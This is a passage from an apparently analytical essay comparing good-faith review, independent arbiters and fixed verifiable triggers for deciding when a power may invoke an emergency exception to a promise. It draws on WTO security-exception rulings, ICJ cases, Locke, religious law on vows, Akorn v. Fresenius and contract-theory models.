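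France told the Court that this decision was its alone. Djibouti replied that either party could then ignore the treaty whenever it liked. The Court accepted that France had "very considerable discretion", but held that the duty of good faith in Article 26 still limited that discretion and that the Court could check whether France had complied. It found that France had complied, but faulted it for not giving Djibouti its reasons, as another article of the treaty required. The community's lawyers might want a similar article requiring reasons, since a tribunal can hardly test the honesty of reasons that the power never gave.

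### Russia's transit bans

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over GATT's rules in 1995, produced its first ruling on Article XXI in 2019. Ukraine complained that Russia was obstructing its trade with Central Asia. From 2016, Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan or Kyrgyzstan could cross Russia by road or rail only if they entered from Belarus, under seal and with registration cards. Russia also banned some goods from crossing at all, having imposed narrower bans in 2014. It defended these measures only by invoking the exception for action taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations", and argued that the WTO had no authority to examine the matter further.

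In the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), a panel considered how much the words "which it considers" in GATT's security exception leave to a state's own judgment. They could let the state decide only whether a measure is necessary, or also which security interests are essential, or even whether there is an emergency. The panel rejected the last reading, saying that invoking the article was not an "incantation that shields a challenged measure from all scrutiny". It found that GATT's drafters had given states some latitude over their interests and needs, but had curbed abuse by listing the circumstances in which states could use it.

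The panel therefore decided for itself whether an emergency existed and whether Russia had acted during it. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Russia had described its own emergency only indirectly. It cited information it could not disclose, described a "hypothetical" neighbour that suffers unrest and loses control of its border, and pointed the panel to a paragraph about Crimea in one of Ukraine's trade reports. The panel thought this identified the emergency well enough, and found proof in a United Nations resolution of December 2016 that recognised an armed conflict and in the sanctions several countries had imposed on Russia.

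The panel did not ask who was responsible for the conflict, which it considered irrelevant. It called this kind of emergency a "fundamental change of circumstances", the phrase used in Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, but did not apply that article's conditions, such as the bar on relying on a change caused by one's own breach. The sanctions that other countries had imposed on Russia were part of the evidence for the emergency that excused Russia's conduct.

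The panel left the remaining questions to Russia, within limits. A state may generally define its own essential security interests, which the panel understood as protecting its territory and people from external threats and maintaining public order at home. But it must define them in good faith, may not relabel a trade interest as a security interest, and must describe them well enough to show that they are genuine. In a war the interests are fairly obvious, but the further a situation is from armed conflict, the more specific the state must be. Russia had said very little, but the panel called its explanation "minimally satisfactory" in the circumstances.

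The measures also had to meet a "minimum requirement of plausibility". The panel asked whether they were so remote from or unrelated to the emergency that Russia could not plausibly have adopted them to protect its security. They passed because they all restricted traffic from Ukraine, most of it across a border that the conflict had made insecure. Russia was entitled to decide whether the measures were necessary, so the panel did not ask whether a milder restriction would have worked. It did find that Ukraine would have had a prima facie case on its main transit claims if Russia had imposed the measures in normal times.

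### Saudi Arabia and the pirate broadcaster

The next case showed the kind of claim that can fail the plausibility requirement. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia cut all diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar, which it accused of supporting terrorism. Soon afterwards a pirate channel called beoutQ began selling the sports broadcasts of beIN, a Qatari company. According to the WTO panel's report, investigators bought beoutQ receivers from 24 shops in three Saudi cities in November 2017 alone, and the head of a Saudi newspaper had promised on Twitter that "Saudi heroes" would pirate all of beIN's content. The Saudi authorities brought no prosecution, and beIN could not find a Saudi lawyer to take its case because of measures against showing sympathy for Qatar.

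Qatar complained under the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, whose security exception repeats Article XXI almost word for word. The panel took over the approach of the Russian case and arranged it in four steps:

1. Was there a war or other emergency in international relations?
2. Did the state act during it?
3. Did the state describe its essential security interests well enough for anyone to assess the connection?
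4. Were its actions so remote from the emergency that it could not plausibly have considered them necessary?

*Saudi Arabia-IP Rights and the security exception* (2020), a blog post on the ruling, observes that the panel seems to have adopted this approach largely because the parties and most other participating governments agreed with it. The case was therefore a better test of how the standard works than of whether it is right.

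On the first step, the panel found that an emergency existed, based partly on Saudi Arabia's own decision to cut ties. Qatar objected that a state could then create an emergency by reacting to one, and Japan called the argument "circular reasoning". According to *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025), which reproduces much of the report, the panel relied on a combination of facts, including similar steps by other countries. But it also counted the Saudi accusations of terrorism as evidence of a crisis, without deciding whether they were true. A promisor can therefore supply at least some of the evidence for an emergency by acting as if there is one.

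At the fourth step, the panel treated the two Saudi measures differently. Denying beIN a lawyer was plausibly part of a general policy of ending contact with Qataris, so the exception covered it. But the panel could find no reason why prosecuting the pirates would require anyone in Saudi Arabia to deal with beIN or any other Qatari. WITA's *Qatar's WTO dispute with Saudi Arabia* explains that the panel did not think the failure to prosecute was factually related to the breakdown in relations. The piracy also harmed rights holders in countries that had no part in the quarrel, as Brazil and the European Union pointed out. The ruling was the first in which an international tribunal rejected a state's reliance on an explicit self-judging clause, but it never became binding because Saudi Arabia appealed to a body that could no longer hear appeals.

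In December 2022 other WTO panels ruled on American tariffs on steel and aluminium, and on a requirement that importers label goods from Hong Kong as Chinese. The United States argued that Article XXI was entirely self-judging. The panels disagreed, and held that neither the global surplus of steel and aluminium nor events in Hong Kong amounted to an emergency in international relations. They therefore ruled against the United States without having to consider whether its reasons were plausible. They could do so because the clause contained an objective condition that they decided for themselves, and a clause without one would not have let them rule against the United States on this ground.

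### The settlement under review

The settlement promise, as originally worded, does not expressly make the power the judge of whether a grave threat has arisen, so a tribunal would probably decide that for itself rather than review the power's good faith. Suppose instead that the power had insisted on an exception for measures "which it considers necessary for common security in time of grave threat".

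A tribunal that followed the WTO panels would first decide whether there was a grave threat and whether the power had acted while the threat lasted. If the power seized the trucks a year before its neighbour began to arm, it would lose on the dates alone. The tribunal would then look for a plausible connection between the threat and each seizure. If the power also took the community's pension fund and spent it on a football stadium, the tribunal could reject that seizure but still allow the seizure of the trucks, which could carry soldiers. The Saudi panel split its ruling in much the same way.

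A plausible pretext would pass a good-faith review. Imagine that the neighbour really is massing troops, and that the power's treasury has wanted the community's farmland for years. The power announces that the army needs the land for training. Any army might need such land, and the cabinet minutes that would reveal the real motive are secret. A dishonest motive would legally be bad faith, but the community would have to prove it, and evidence of a second motive might not be enough. Ukraine argued that the 2016 restrictions were retaliation for its trade agreement with the European Union. The WTO panel accepted that they were a direct response to that agreement, but called this only a "partial explanation", because it thought Ukraine's turn towards Europe was closely connected with the emergency.

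The tribunal would also do little to stop the power from taking more than it needed. If the army needed a tenth of the farmland and the power took all of it, an arbiter who asked about reasonable alternatives would object, but a tribunal that leaves necessity to the power would object only if the seizure was so excessive that it no longer looked like a defence measure. The power could also provoke its neighbour and then rely on the neighbour's response as the emergency, since the panel in the Russian case thought it irrelevant who had caused the emergency.

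Secrecy causes the opposite problem. Russia could say little about its emergency because newspapers had already reported it. If the power learns of an invasion plan from its informer while the border still looks peaceful, it may have no public evidence to show the tribunal. A less obvious emergency requires more explanation, but the power can safely reveal less about it. An honest power may lose as a result, even under a standard designed to give it the benefit of the doubt.

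### Vagueness and intrusion

Ma rejects good-faith review partly because nobody has defined it well. William Burke-White and Andreas von Staden proposed asking whether a state had engaged in "honest and fair dealing" and whether it had a "rational basis" for its claim. Ma finds it hard to distinguish these tests from each other or from good faith itself. Investment tribunals also lack a mechanism for keeping their interpretations consistent, and Ma notes that they have disagreed even about how to determine a company's nationality.

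The Saudi panel's four steps, which came a year after Ma's article, partly resolve this complaint, because a government can now tell roughly what it must show, at least in a trade dispute. "Plausible" is still a matter of judgment, but so is "necessary". The Argentine tribunals read that word in two quite different ways when they reviewed the same clause without deferring to the state.

Ma also doubts that a tribunal can assess good faith without examining the substance of a decision, and so second-guessing the government. Ma is partly right, because the panel had to consider what a prosecution would involve before it could reject Saudi Arabia's refusal to prosecute. But the panel did not ask whether isolating Qatar was a sensible way to fight terrorism, which would have been a much larger inquiry. The risk of second-guessing probably increases when the emergency is obscure and the tribunal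 has to press for details.

The United States makes a more basic objection, that states never agreed to such review. When WTO members discussed the Russian ruling in April 2019, the US representative said that every government had understood for over seventy years that it could judge its own security needs. In the same statement, which Weiler and colleagues reproduce, the representative complained that the panel had made Russia's case for it after Russia declined to argue one. The second complaint is fair, because the panel supplied much of Russia's argument, and a stricter panel might have ruled against Russia for saying so little.

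The claim about what states agreed is weaker, because later agreement among many governments does not prove what the drafters of 1947 intended. The United States did ask the International Court of Justice to apply a good-faith limit against Bulgaria, before changing its mind. At the 2019 meeting the European Union praised the ruling, and Australia said that deference to a state's judgment was "not absolute". Russia, which won the case, called the outcome well balanced, although it had at first denied that the panel could rule at all. A state that wants no review can also say so in a reinforced clause, and the promisee then at least knows what it is being offered.

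### Is the check too weak?

The United Arab Emirates, which sided with Saudi Arabia, described the plausibility requirement as "a very low bar". The promisor has met this requirement in most cases so far. Leaving aside the American cases, tribunals have applied a good-faith or plausibility check to France's refusal, Russia's restrictions and two Saudi measures, and have rejected one of the four. Four cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but the result can serve as a starting point for the invented example.

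Suppose that good-faith review stops a quarter of false claims and wrongly rejects 2% of genuine ones, mostly because the evidence is secret. Opportunistic release then falls from 28.5% of periods to about 21.4%, and wrongful holding occurs in 0.1%. The expected harm over a hundred periods is about 21.4 + 0.1*k*, where *k* is again the harm of a wrongful holding relative to an opportunistic release. Good-faith review is the best of the four arrangements when *k* is between about 21 and 71. Below that range, the independent arbiter's expected harm of 2.85 + *k* is lower, and above it, the promisor's 28.5 is lower. Good-faith review therefore suits parties who think a wrongful holding is much worse than an opportunistic release, but not so much worse that they would rather have no check at all.

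The result depends heavily on how many false claims the tribunal can recognise. If it stopped only 5% of them, the harm from review would be about 27.1 + 0.1*k*. Review would then never be the best choice, because the arbiter would do less harm when *k* was below about 27, and the promisor alone would do less harm when *k* was above about 14.

Counting rejected claims leaves out those that a promisor never makes. A government that must explain itself in public may drop a claim it would be embarrassed to defend, which would make review more valuable than the figures suggest. But a government may also learn to prepare a better explanation. After the Saudi ruling, a government that wanted to tolerate piracy would know to connect its inaction to the emergency in advance, perhaps by ordering its prosecutors not to accept evidence from Qatar.

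## The case for an independent arbiter

Unlike a tribunal that reviews only good faith, an independent arbiter can rule against a government that sincerely believes in a grave threat.

### Judging one's own cause

In *Second Treatise on Government* (1690), John Locke imagined people living without a government, each entitled to enforce the law of nature. He expected and accepted the objection that people should not judge their own cases, because self-love would make them favour themselves and their friends, and passion and revenge would make them punish others too harshly. He concluded that civil government was the proper remedy.

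Self-love can mislead even an honest judge. A power that wants the farmland may come to believe in the threat that would justify taking it. A tribunal looking for bad faith would find none, so Locke's argument supports a stronger remedy than good-faith review.

According to Locke, people leave the state of nature, his term for life without a government, by "setting up a judge on earth" who can settle their disputes and redress their injuries. People without such a judge remain in the state of nature, whatever other ties they have. Locke concluded that absolute monarchy is not a form of civil government, because subjects have nobody to appeal to against the monarch.

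Locke admitted that sometimes no such judge exists. He wrote that independent rulers are in a state of nature towards one another. Even within a country, a ruler and his people may disagree about whether he has abused his powers, and nobody above them can decide. Locke suggested the people as a whole as umpire, but if the ruler refuses, they can only make an "appeal to Heaven", by which Locke meant armed resistance. Under his principle, the power cannot judge its own promise, but the community still has to negotiate for another judge. It has to do so before it leaves, while the power still wants its land.

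### The law of vows

Two religious traditions had already distinguished, in their laws on vows, between what justifies release and who decides whether it is justified. People who make vows are strongly tempted to decide this for themselves, because the promise is made to God and no promisee comes to court to object.

In his *Summa Theologiae* (II-II, question 88), the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas considered separately whether a vow can be set aside and who decides. He argued in article 10 that a person who makes a vow makes a kind of law for himself. Laws suit most cases but not all, and a vow may turn out to be harmful, useless or an obstacle to a greater good. Somebody must then decide that it need not be kept. In article 12, Aquinas gave this decision to a prelate, a church superior who stands in God's place and can say what God would accept.

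Aquinas limited the prelate's discretion too. If a prelate, for no apparent reason, releases someone from a vow to enter a religious order, that person still sins by staying out. If there is a reason for doubt, the person may rely on the prelate's decision but not on their own judgment. Aquinas allowed one possible exception, for someone who has vowed a clearly unlawful act and cannot reach the prelate. A similar exception in the settlement would let the power act alone only when the danger is obvious and it cannot reach the arbiter. But Aquinas's prelate speaks for the promisee, so the closest equivalent in the settlement would be a judge the community chose.

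Rabbinic law starts from a verse in Numbers that says a man who makes a vow must not break his word. In the Babylonian Talmud (Hagigah 10a), the sage Samuel reads this to mean that he himself may not break it, but others may release him. A sage or three laymen can grant the release.

The rabbis disagreed about whether new circumstances are a ground for release from a vow, but neither side let the person who made the vow decide for himself. In the Mishnah, the legal code on which the Talmud comments, a man vows never to enter a certain house, which later becomes a synagogue (Nedarim 9:2). He says he would never have made the vow if he had known. Rabbi Eliezer would release him, but the majority, called the Sages, would not. Later commentators commonly explain that release depends on finding a mistake in the original vow, and that a man is not mistaken about an event nobody could have expected.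 The rule in Article 62 of the Vienna Convention is almost the opposite, since it excludes changes that the parties foresaw.

Talmudic law also protects the other person affected by an oath. In Nedarim 65a, Zedekiah, king of Judah, swears to Nebuchadnezzar of Babylon that he will keep an embarrassing secret, and later has the judges of his own people release him. Nebuchadnezzar asks them whether they could do this without the other party present. They admit that they could not, and have no answer when he asks why they did it. A promisor that takes its case to its own judges without the promisee present gets little more than another opinion from its own side.

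### Notice, objection and conciliation

International law separates the ground from the judge less completely. Article 62 sets out the ground, and Articles 65 to 68 of the United Nations convention set out what a state must do if it wants to rely on it:

1. The state notifies the other parties in writing of what it proposes to do and why.
2. It gives them at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency.
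3. If nobody objects, it may carry out its proposal by sending them a formal instrument.
4. If somebody objects, the parties must look for a solution by peaceful means of their choice, such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration.
5. If they find none within twelve months of the objection, any party to the dispute can ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation.
6. A commission of five conciliators hears both sides and reports within twelve months of being set up.

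The report does not bind the parties on either the facts or the law. Even if the commission finds that no grave threat exists, the power can keep the farmland. The convention lets either party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice for a binding decision only when the dispute is about whether a treaty conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that no treaty may depart from it.

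Many governments wanted an independent arbiter for claims of changed circumstances. Schwelb reports that Denmark would have denied release to any state unwilling to submit the dispute to a tribunal, and that Japan proposed a standing body to rule on questions such as whether a change "radically" transforms obligations. The International Law Commission replied that the risk of abuse was no greater than with other grounds for ending a treaty, and that a valid principle should not be rejected because a state might invoke it in bad faith. It relied on strict conditions rather than an arbiter. In 1968 thirteen states from four regions proposed conciliation followed by arbitration, but at the final session in 1969 the proposal won a majority without reaching the two-thirds it needed. The Soviet bloc and many newer states opposed compulsory adjudication, and non-binding conciliation was part of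 the compromise that secured the convention's adoption.

The procedure is slow as well as weak. If the objection arrives at the end of the three months and each later step takes its full time, the parties wait 31 months for the report. Missed deadlines for appointments can add another four months. The convention does not say whether a state may go ahead if the other side rejects the report. It also lets a state give notice for the first time when answering a complaint that it has broken the treaty. The power could therefore seize the assets first and plead changed circumstances when the community protests. It loses the plea only if it knew the facts and then either agreed that the treaty continues or behaved as though it does.

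The rules for appointing the conciliators are more robust. Each side appoints two, one of its own nationality and one of another, and these four choose a chairman. If either side refuses to appoint, or the four cannot agree, the Secretary-General makes the appointment. Without this default, a promisor could prevent a hearing by doing nothing. The peace treaties of 1947 with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania provided for commissions with one member from each side and a third whom the Secretary-General could name if the parties disagreed. When Britain and the United States accused the three governments of violating human rights, all three refused to appoint anyone. The International Court of Justice advised in 1950 that the governments had a duty to appoint their members, but that the Secretary-General could not name the third member until they had done so, and the commissions never sat.

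The convention covers only treaties between states, so even the better rules would not help the community unless it had become a state. States also nominate the people on the official list of conciliators, for renewable five-year terms. A conciliator who wants another term has some reason to avoid offending the government that nominated him. The community would need to write its own procedure into the settlement.

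### Two disputes in The Hague

The convention leaves in place any stronger procedure the parties have already agreed on, and such an agreement brought Iceland's claim of changed circumstances before the International Court of Justice. In April 1972, after Iceland announced a 50-mile fishing zone, Britain sued under the two countries' 1961 agreement. Iceland declared the agreement over, citing changes in fishing techniques and its own vital interests, and refused to appear.

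Britain argued in its written pleading that a change of circumstances never ends a treaty automatically and never permits a denunciation that the other side cannot challenge. A state has only a right to *call for* termination, and if the other side disputes the call, some body with power to decide must determine whether the conditions are met. The Court summarised this argument in its 1973 judgment but did not adopt it as a general rule. It said that in this case the 1961 agreement already supplied "the procedural complement to the doctrine of changed circumstances", because it sent such disputes to the Court. The Court also relied on its power to settle disputes about its own jurisdiction. The phrase "procedural complement" suggests some sympathy with Britain's view, but the Court did not hold that a state must submit to a judge when no agreement provides for one.

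The Court held that a change must make performance "something essentially different from that originally undertaken". Iceland had promised to let the Court hear disputes over wider fishing limits, and this was such a dispute. New trawlers and dwindling fish might affect whether Iceland could justify a wider zone, but they did not alter its promise to let the Court hear the dispute. A clause that appoints an arbiter can therefore survive the change that the arbiter has to assess, since otherwise a party could remove the arbiter by announcing that circumstances had changed.

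In the dispute over the Danube dams, Hungary pleaded both changed circumstances and necessity, which requires a grave and imminent peril. In its 1997 judgment, the Court said that a state pleading necessity "is not the sole judge" of whether the conditions for it have been met. It did not say this about Article 62, but it did examine Hungary's plea of changed circumstances afresh. It also held that Articles 65 to 67 generally reflect customary law, or at least contain procedural principles based on good faith, so states outside the convention also have some duty to give notice and reasons.

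An arbiter who decides afresh can also find fault on both sides. The Court held that Hungary had no right to abandon its works in 1989, and that Czechoslovakia acted unlawfully in 1992 by putting into operation a substitute scheme that diverted most of the Danube onto its own territory. The treaty remained in force, and the Court told the parties to negotiate how to carry it out. A tribunal in the settlement example could similarly find that a threat existed, allow the power to borrow the trucks, and order it to return the farmland.

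Delay is a serious objection to such courts. Britain waited 27 months for a final judgment on the fishing limits, and Hungary and Slovakia waited more than four years after submitting their case. Interim orders help a little. In August 1972, four months after Britain sued, the Court ordered Iceland not to enforce its new limits against British boats and Britain to keep its annual catch below 170,000 tonnes. The order was meant to give each side partial protection while the Court considered the case, but Iceland ignored it.

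### A court that found a sufficient change

A promisor might object that courts never grant release, in which case an arbiter would be no better for the promisor than a promise without exceptions. Iceland and Hungary both lost. In 1998 the European Court of Justice did uphold the European Community's suspension of trade concessions to Yugoslavia, which had fallen into civil war. But this was the Community's own court, and it asked only whether the Community had made a manifest error.

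Commercial law provides a better example. In April 2017 the German healthcare company Fresenius agreed to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for about $4.3 billion. The contract let Fresenius withdraw if Akorn suffered a "material adverse effect", a common merger term for a serious and lasting loss of value. Akorn's main products then faced new competition. Its revenue fell by about a quarter in 2017, and it went from an operating profit to a loss. Whistleblowers also reported problems at its laboratories, and investigators found that much of the data Akorn had given regulators was unreliable. Fresenius withdrew in April 2018, and Akorn sued to force it to complete the purchase.

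In *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018), Delaware's Court of Chancery released the buyer, Fresenius, from the deal. Fresenius had to prove that circumstances had changed. The contract left general industry risks with Fresenius, so the judge asked whether Akorn had suffered more than its competitors, and found that it had. He also asked whether the decline was likely to last, and found no sign of recovery. He put the cost of the regulatory problems at about $900 million, or 21% of Akorn's value under the deal, and judged this material too. In earlier cases, the same court had held buyers to their contracts and criticised them for regretting a purchase because of a general downturn, then claiming a material adverse effect they did not seem to believe in. Lawyers generally regard *Akorn* as the court's first decision to release a buyer because of a material adverse effect.

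The case shows that an arbiter with good evidence can tell regret from a sufficient change in circumstances. The judge heard witnesses for five days and could read both companies' internal messages. He ruled about five months after Akorn sued, and Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the decision two months later. Akorn filed for bankruptcy in 2020, which suggests that its decline was real, although losing the sale may have contributed to the bankruptcy.

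A court can rarely obtain a government's internal messages in the same way. The Delaware court also had authority over both companies, whereas the community needs the power's consent to any hearing. *Akorn* therefore supports the claim that outsiders can judge changed circumstances competently, but it offers little evidence about whether they can do so when the promisor is a state with secrets.

### Free below a threshold, proof above it

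Proof takes time and money, so the parties may not want an arbiter to examine every small departure from a promise. Two economic models suggest a way to decide which ones to send to an arbiter. *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020) considers a principal who sets the rules and an agent who always prefers a higher action than the principal would choose. The action might be a level of public spending, or the share of the community's assets that the power takes. Only the agent sees its true need, *θ*, and verifying it costs the principal *c*.

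If *c* is low enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent may choose any action below the threshold without verification, which avoids the cost of checking small claims. To go above the threshold, the agent must request verification, and is then allowed only the action that is efficient given the verified *θ*, which is less than it would like.

At a higher *c*, this rule may stop being optimal. The principal may do better to require verification only for intermediate actions and let the agent take a small action or an extreme one without proof. This is roughly because the agent wants only somewhat more than it needs. An agent with a moderate need would find the extreme action excessive, so it has no reason to feign an extreme need, and the principal can save the cost of checking. This works only if the principal can commit in advance to outcomes she will later know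 to be inefficient. If she cannot, a threshold with an escape clause is optimal whatever verification costs.

The more complicated rule would be dangerous in the settlement example because the power would like all the assets even if it faced no threat. Letting it take everything without proof would encourage it to do so. The community should insist on the simple threshold, even if verification is expensive.

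*Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) applies a similar design to tariffs. Trade agreements usually set a cap on each tariff. A government may choose any rate below the cap, but may exceed it only by showing that imports are seriously injuring a domestic industry. In the model, *θ* is the political pressure on the government from this industry. The two countries together do best with a tariff of *θ*/(2 − *θ*). The importing government wants a higher one, because a tariff also forces foreign exporters to lower their prices.

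The gap between the tariff a country would set on its own and the jointly best tariff depends on the importer's market power. Suppose *θ* is 0.2, which makes the jointly best tariff about 11%. With one plausible value of the model's remaining parameter, a country that makes up a quarter of the combined market would set a tariff of about 17% on its own, and one that makes up half would set about 22%. The larger country can push more of the cost onto foreigners, so its own judgment is a worse guide to what suits both sides.

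The model also specifies when proof is worth its cost. Let *W* stand for the joint welfare of the two countries. Verification should begin at the level of pressure, *θ*ₘ, where

*W*(jointly best tariff, *θ*ₘ) − *W*(cap, *θ*ₘ) = *c*.

Below this level, proof costs more than the two countries would gain from a more suitable tariff. The importing government would still want to seek release at a lower level, because it ignores the harm to foreign exporters. An arbiter should therefore turn away some genuine claims that a promisor would pay to have heard. If verification becomes cheaper, the best cap falls or stays the same, because the parties need less unchecked freedom to cope with surprises. More market power also calls for a lower cap and more frequent verification, as long as the importer makes up less than half of the combined market.

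Actual trade agreements broadly fit this pattern. Beshkar and Bond examined more than 416,000 combinations of product and country in the WTO. In 2007 governments kept their tariffs below the cap in 54% of them, but these accounted for only 22% of imports by value. In sectors where importers have more market power, caps are lower and governments more often use safeguards, which are temporary tariffs above the cap. This is a correlation, but earlier theories that left out flexibility did not predict it.

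The comparison with an independent arbiter is imperfect because a WTO member investigates the injury to its own industry, and an outsider examines the evidence only if another member brings a dispute. Both models assume that verification reveals the truth without error, and neither considers a promisor that ignores the result. In the settlement, too, the more a promisor can gain at the promisee's expense, the less it should be free to do without proof. A dominant power should therefore have a low threshold, although it is in the best position to demand a high one.

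### The settlement with an arbiter

The community and the power could write such a threshold into their agreement. For example, the power could borrow up to 5% of the assets for ninety days whenever it believes a grave threat exists. To borrow more, or for longer, it would have to prove the threat to an arbiter, who would allow only what the threat requires.

The earlier invented example shows when this helps. Suppose that borrowing below the threshold does a tenth of the harm of a full opportunistic release, and that in a genuine emergency it meets half of the power's need. The power borrows whenever it is tempted, which produces a steady series of small, unjustified loans. The arbiter still grants 80% of genuine claims and 10% of false ones. The expected harm over a hundred periods is then about 5.4 + 0.5*k*, compared with 2.85 + *k* for an arbiter without a threshold. Despite the unjustified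 loans, combining the threshold with an arbiter is the best arrangement so far when a wrongful holding is between about 5 and 40 times as bad as an opportunistic release. An arbiter without a threshold remains best only between about 2.3 and 5 times.

The threshold also reduces the problem of delay, since the power can use the trucks on the first day of an invasion. In a larger emergency, it may need to exceed the threshold before the arbiter can rule. Locke thought that because legislators cannot foresee everything, a state's executive may act for the good of society where the law gives no guidance, until the legislature can conveniently meet. Similarly, the power could take more than 5% immediately if it filed its claim the same day, but it would have to return the excess if the arbiter rejected the claim or failed to rule within, say, sixty days. This suits trucks and farmland better than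 money or a library, because the power could spend the money or burn the library before it had to return them.

Secret evidence is harder to deal with. The arbiter could hear it in private, and a lawyer with security clearance could challenge it on the community's behalf. British immigration courts have used such lawyers, called special advocates, since the late 1990s. But after seeing the secret material, a special advocate generally cannot discuss the case with the client, who may be the only person able to explain why the evidence is wrong. The power may also still choose to lose its claim rather than name its informer to anyone.

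In the invented example, an arbiter without a threshold must recognise more than 60% of genuine claims to be worth having. At 60%, it wrongly holds the promisor to the promise as often as the fixed trigger does, in 2% of periods, and still grants more false claims. If secrecy reduced the share of genuine claims the arbiter recognises to 40%, an arbiter with the threshold would be the best arrangement only for values of *k* between about 10 and 11. The parties should therefore settle how an arbiter will handle secret evidence before they agree to use one.

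The power may also try to capture the arbiter. It can offer a former judge a consultancy, or pay the tribunal's costs and then threaten to stop. If each side appoints one arbitrator and those two choose a third, the third usually decides the case, so the power has most to gain by influencing that choice. The community can reduce the risk by naming the third arbitrator and several substitutes in the agreement, giving them single, non-renewable terms, and depositing their fees abroad in advance. An AI arbiter would have no later career to protect, but someone would still have to choose and maintain it.

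Such precautions work best if the parties take them early. Before the community leaves, neither side knows which future claims will be genuine, and both have some reason to want a competent arbiter. Once the neighbour has begun to arm, each side will judge candidates by how they are likely to vote.

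## The case for triggers written and verified in advance

If the parties agree in advance on the event that permits release, an arbiter has much less to weigh once a dispute begins. Suppose the settlement lets the power borrow the community's trucks only if its neighbour masses 40,000 soldiers near the border. When the power later claims a grave threat, the two sides need only argue about the number of soldiers, not about what "grave" means or whether the cabinet is sincere. The power also has less to gain from trying to win over the arbiter.

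The best argument for a fixed trigger may be that everyone can see whether it has been met. Reputation does little to restrain a power whose evidence is secret. But if the published count is 12,000 and the power takes the trucks anyway, other states can see that its claim is false. An honest power also benefits, because it can cite a count of 45,000 without naming its informer.

Schneider makes a similar point in *Constitutional agents for online governance* about software that always produces the same result from the same inputs. He thinks no system is truly neutral, but people can at least expect a rigid one to follow its rules rather than somebody's interests. He also warns that people are tempted to obey the wording of clear rules while defeating their purpose.

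Investors routinely use fixed triggers. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart 2017), a Nobel lecture in economics, describes research by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg on contracts between investors and start-up founders. These contracts often give the investor control of the board if earnings or net worth fall below an agreed level, and leave the founder more control if the company does well. The investor can gain control this way even if the founder has broken no promise. But both sides can also go to court to enforce the result.

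### What the parties know and what they can prove

Economists call a fact observable if the parties know it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to an outsider. *Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory* distinguishes cases where one party cannot see what the other does from cases where nobody can describe and prove the relevant circumstances to a third party such as a court.

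In the settlement example, only the power knows what its informer reported. Suppose the neighbour's ambassador also threatens war at a private dinner with leaders of both the power and the community. Both sides know about the threat, but neither has a recording, so the threat is observable but not verifiable. An army at the border would be verifiable through satellite images.

Hart's example is a power station that builds next to a coal mine and needs pure coal. Coal has many possible impurities, and the two companies cannot say in advance which will matter. Ten years later, the problem turns out to be ash. Both companies can see that the coal is bad for the station, but the mine may be within its rights to supply it. A limit on ash would have prevented this dispute, but not disputes over other impurities.

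A written term is therefore often a proxy, something provable that stands in for what the parties care about. Bolton (2019), in *Covenant of Good Faith & The Economics of Contracts*, notes that economic models have largely treated written terms this way. The settlement has to refer to soldiers as a proxy for the danger the community cares about. That proxy can miss an invasion that begins with missiles, or be set off by a large army that may only be on exercise.

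The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole doubt that observable facts must remain unprovable. Their work, including *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), suggests that the parties can write a game into the contract that rewards honesty. For example, the power might value the trucks at 10 in a real emergency and 4 otherwise. If the power claims release, the community may challenge the claim. The challenged power then pays a fine of 5 and must either hire the trucks for a further 7 or leave them alone. It would pay 7 only in a real emergency. If it pays, the community has challenged an honest claim and also owes a fine of 5. If it declines, the community keeps the trucks and collects the power's fine. The hire fee and any other fine go to a charity, so neither side profits from them.

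The community then has reason to challenge only false claims, and the power has no reason to make them. An outsider only has to check who paid what. But the game requires both sides to know the truth, so it does not help with the informer's report. It also requires the power to pay the fine.

### Drafting a trigger for the settlement

A trigger has five parts, and the settlement's lawyers might fill them in as follows:

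- **Variable:** the number of the neighbour's soldiers near the common border.
- **Threshold:** at least 40,000 of them within 50 kilometres on ten consecutive days.
- **Data source:** images from two satellite companies that the agreement names.
- **Measurer:** a firm of analysts in a third country, which publishes its count within two days.
- **Consequence:** the power may borrow the community's trucks for ninety days.

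A trigger based on the number of a neighbour's soldiers is easier to verify than one based on threats, but somebody still has to decide whether reservists, border police or an ally's troops count. Even ordinary words can cause disputes, as Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*. Traders on Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, could not agree whether an interim agreement satisfied a contract that required a "permanent" peace deal.

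The threshold gives the neighbour a reason to stop at 39,000. The ten-day condition screens out short exercises, but an invader could cross the border on the fourth day.

The data source may not show what the parties need. Clouds can hide the border for a week, and satellite images show tents and vehicles more readily than soldiers. A source can also be wrong. Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) describes a bet on whether DOGE, the American cost-cutting office linked to Elon Musk, would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts. The drafters of the rules chose to rely on a tracking website's figure rather than the true amount. The site showed more than $3 billion, but Protos says that figure rested on false claims by DOGE.

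Some facts can be verified only after a deadline has passed. Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May 2026 but disclosed the sale on 1 June. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* (2026), traders had put more than $60 million through a contract on whether the company would sell any by 31 May. Polymarket took the view that confirmation after the deadline did not count. The settlement should therefore specify whether the ten days run from when the troops arrive or from when the analysts publish their count.

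The analysts have to turn the images into a single number. If they think there are between 38,000 and 43,000 soldiers, the method they choose for settling on one figure decides whether the trigger has been met. They may also hope that the power will hire them again.

Drafters need to define the consequence of a trigger as carefully as the triggering event. Otherwise, the power may claim the rest of its ninety days even if the neighbour withdraws on the twelfth day, or claim another ninety if the troops stay. The drafters also need to specify which vehicles count as trucks and who pays for any that are returned damaged.

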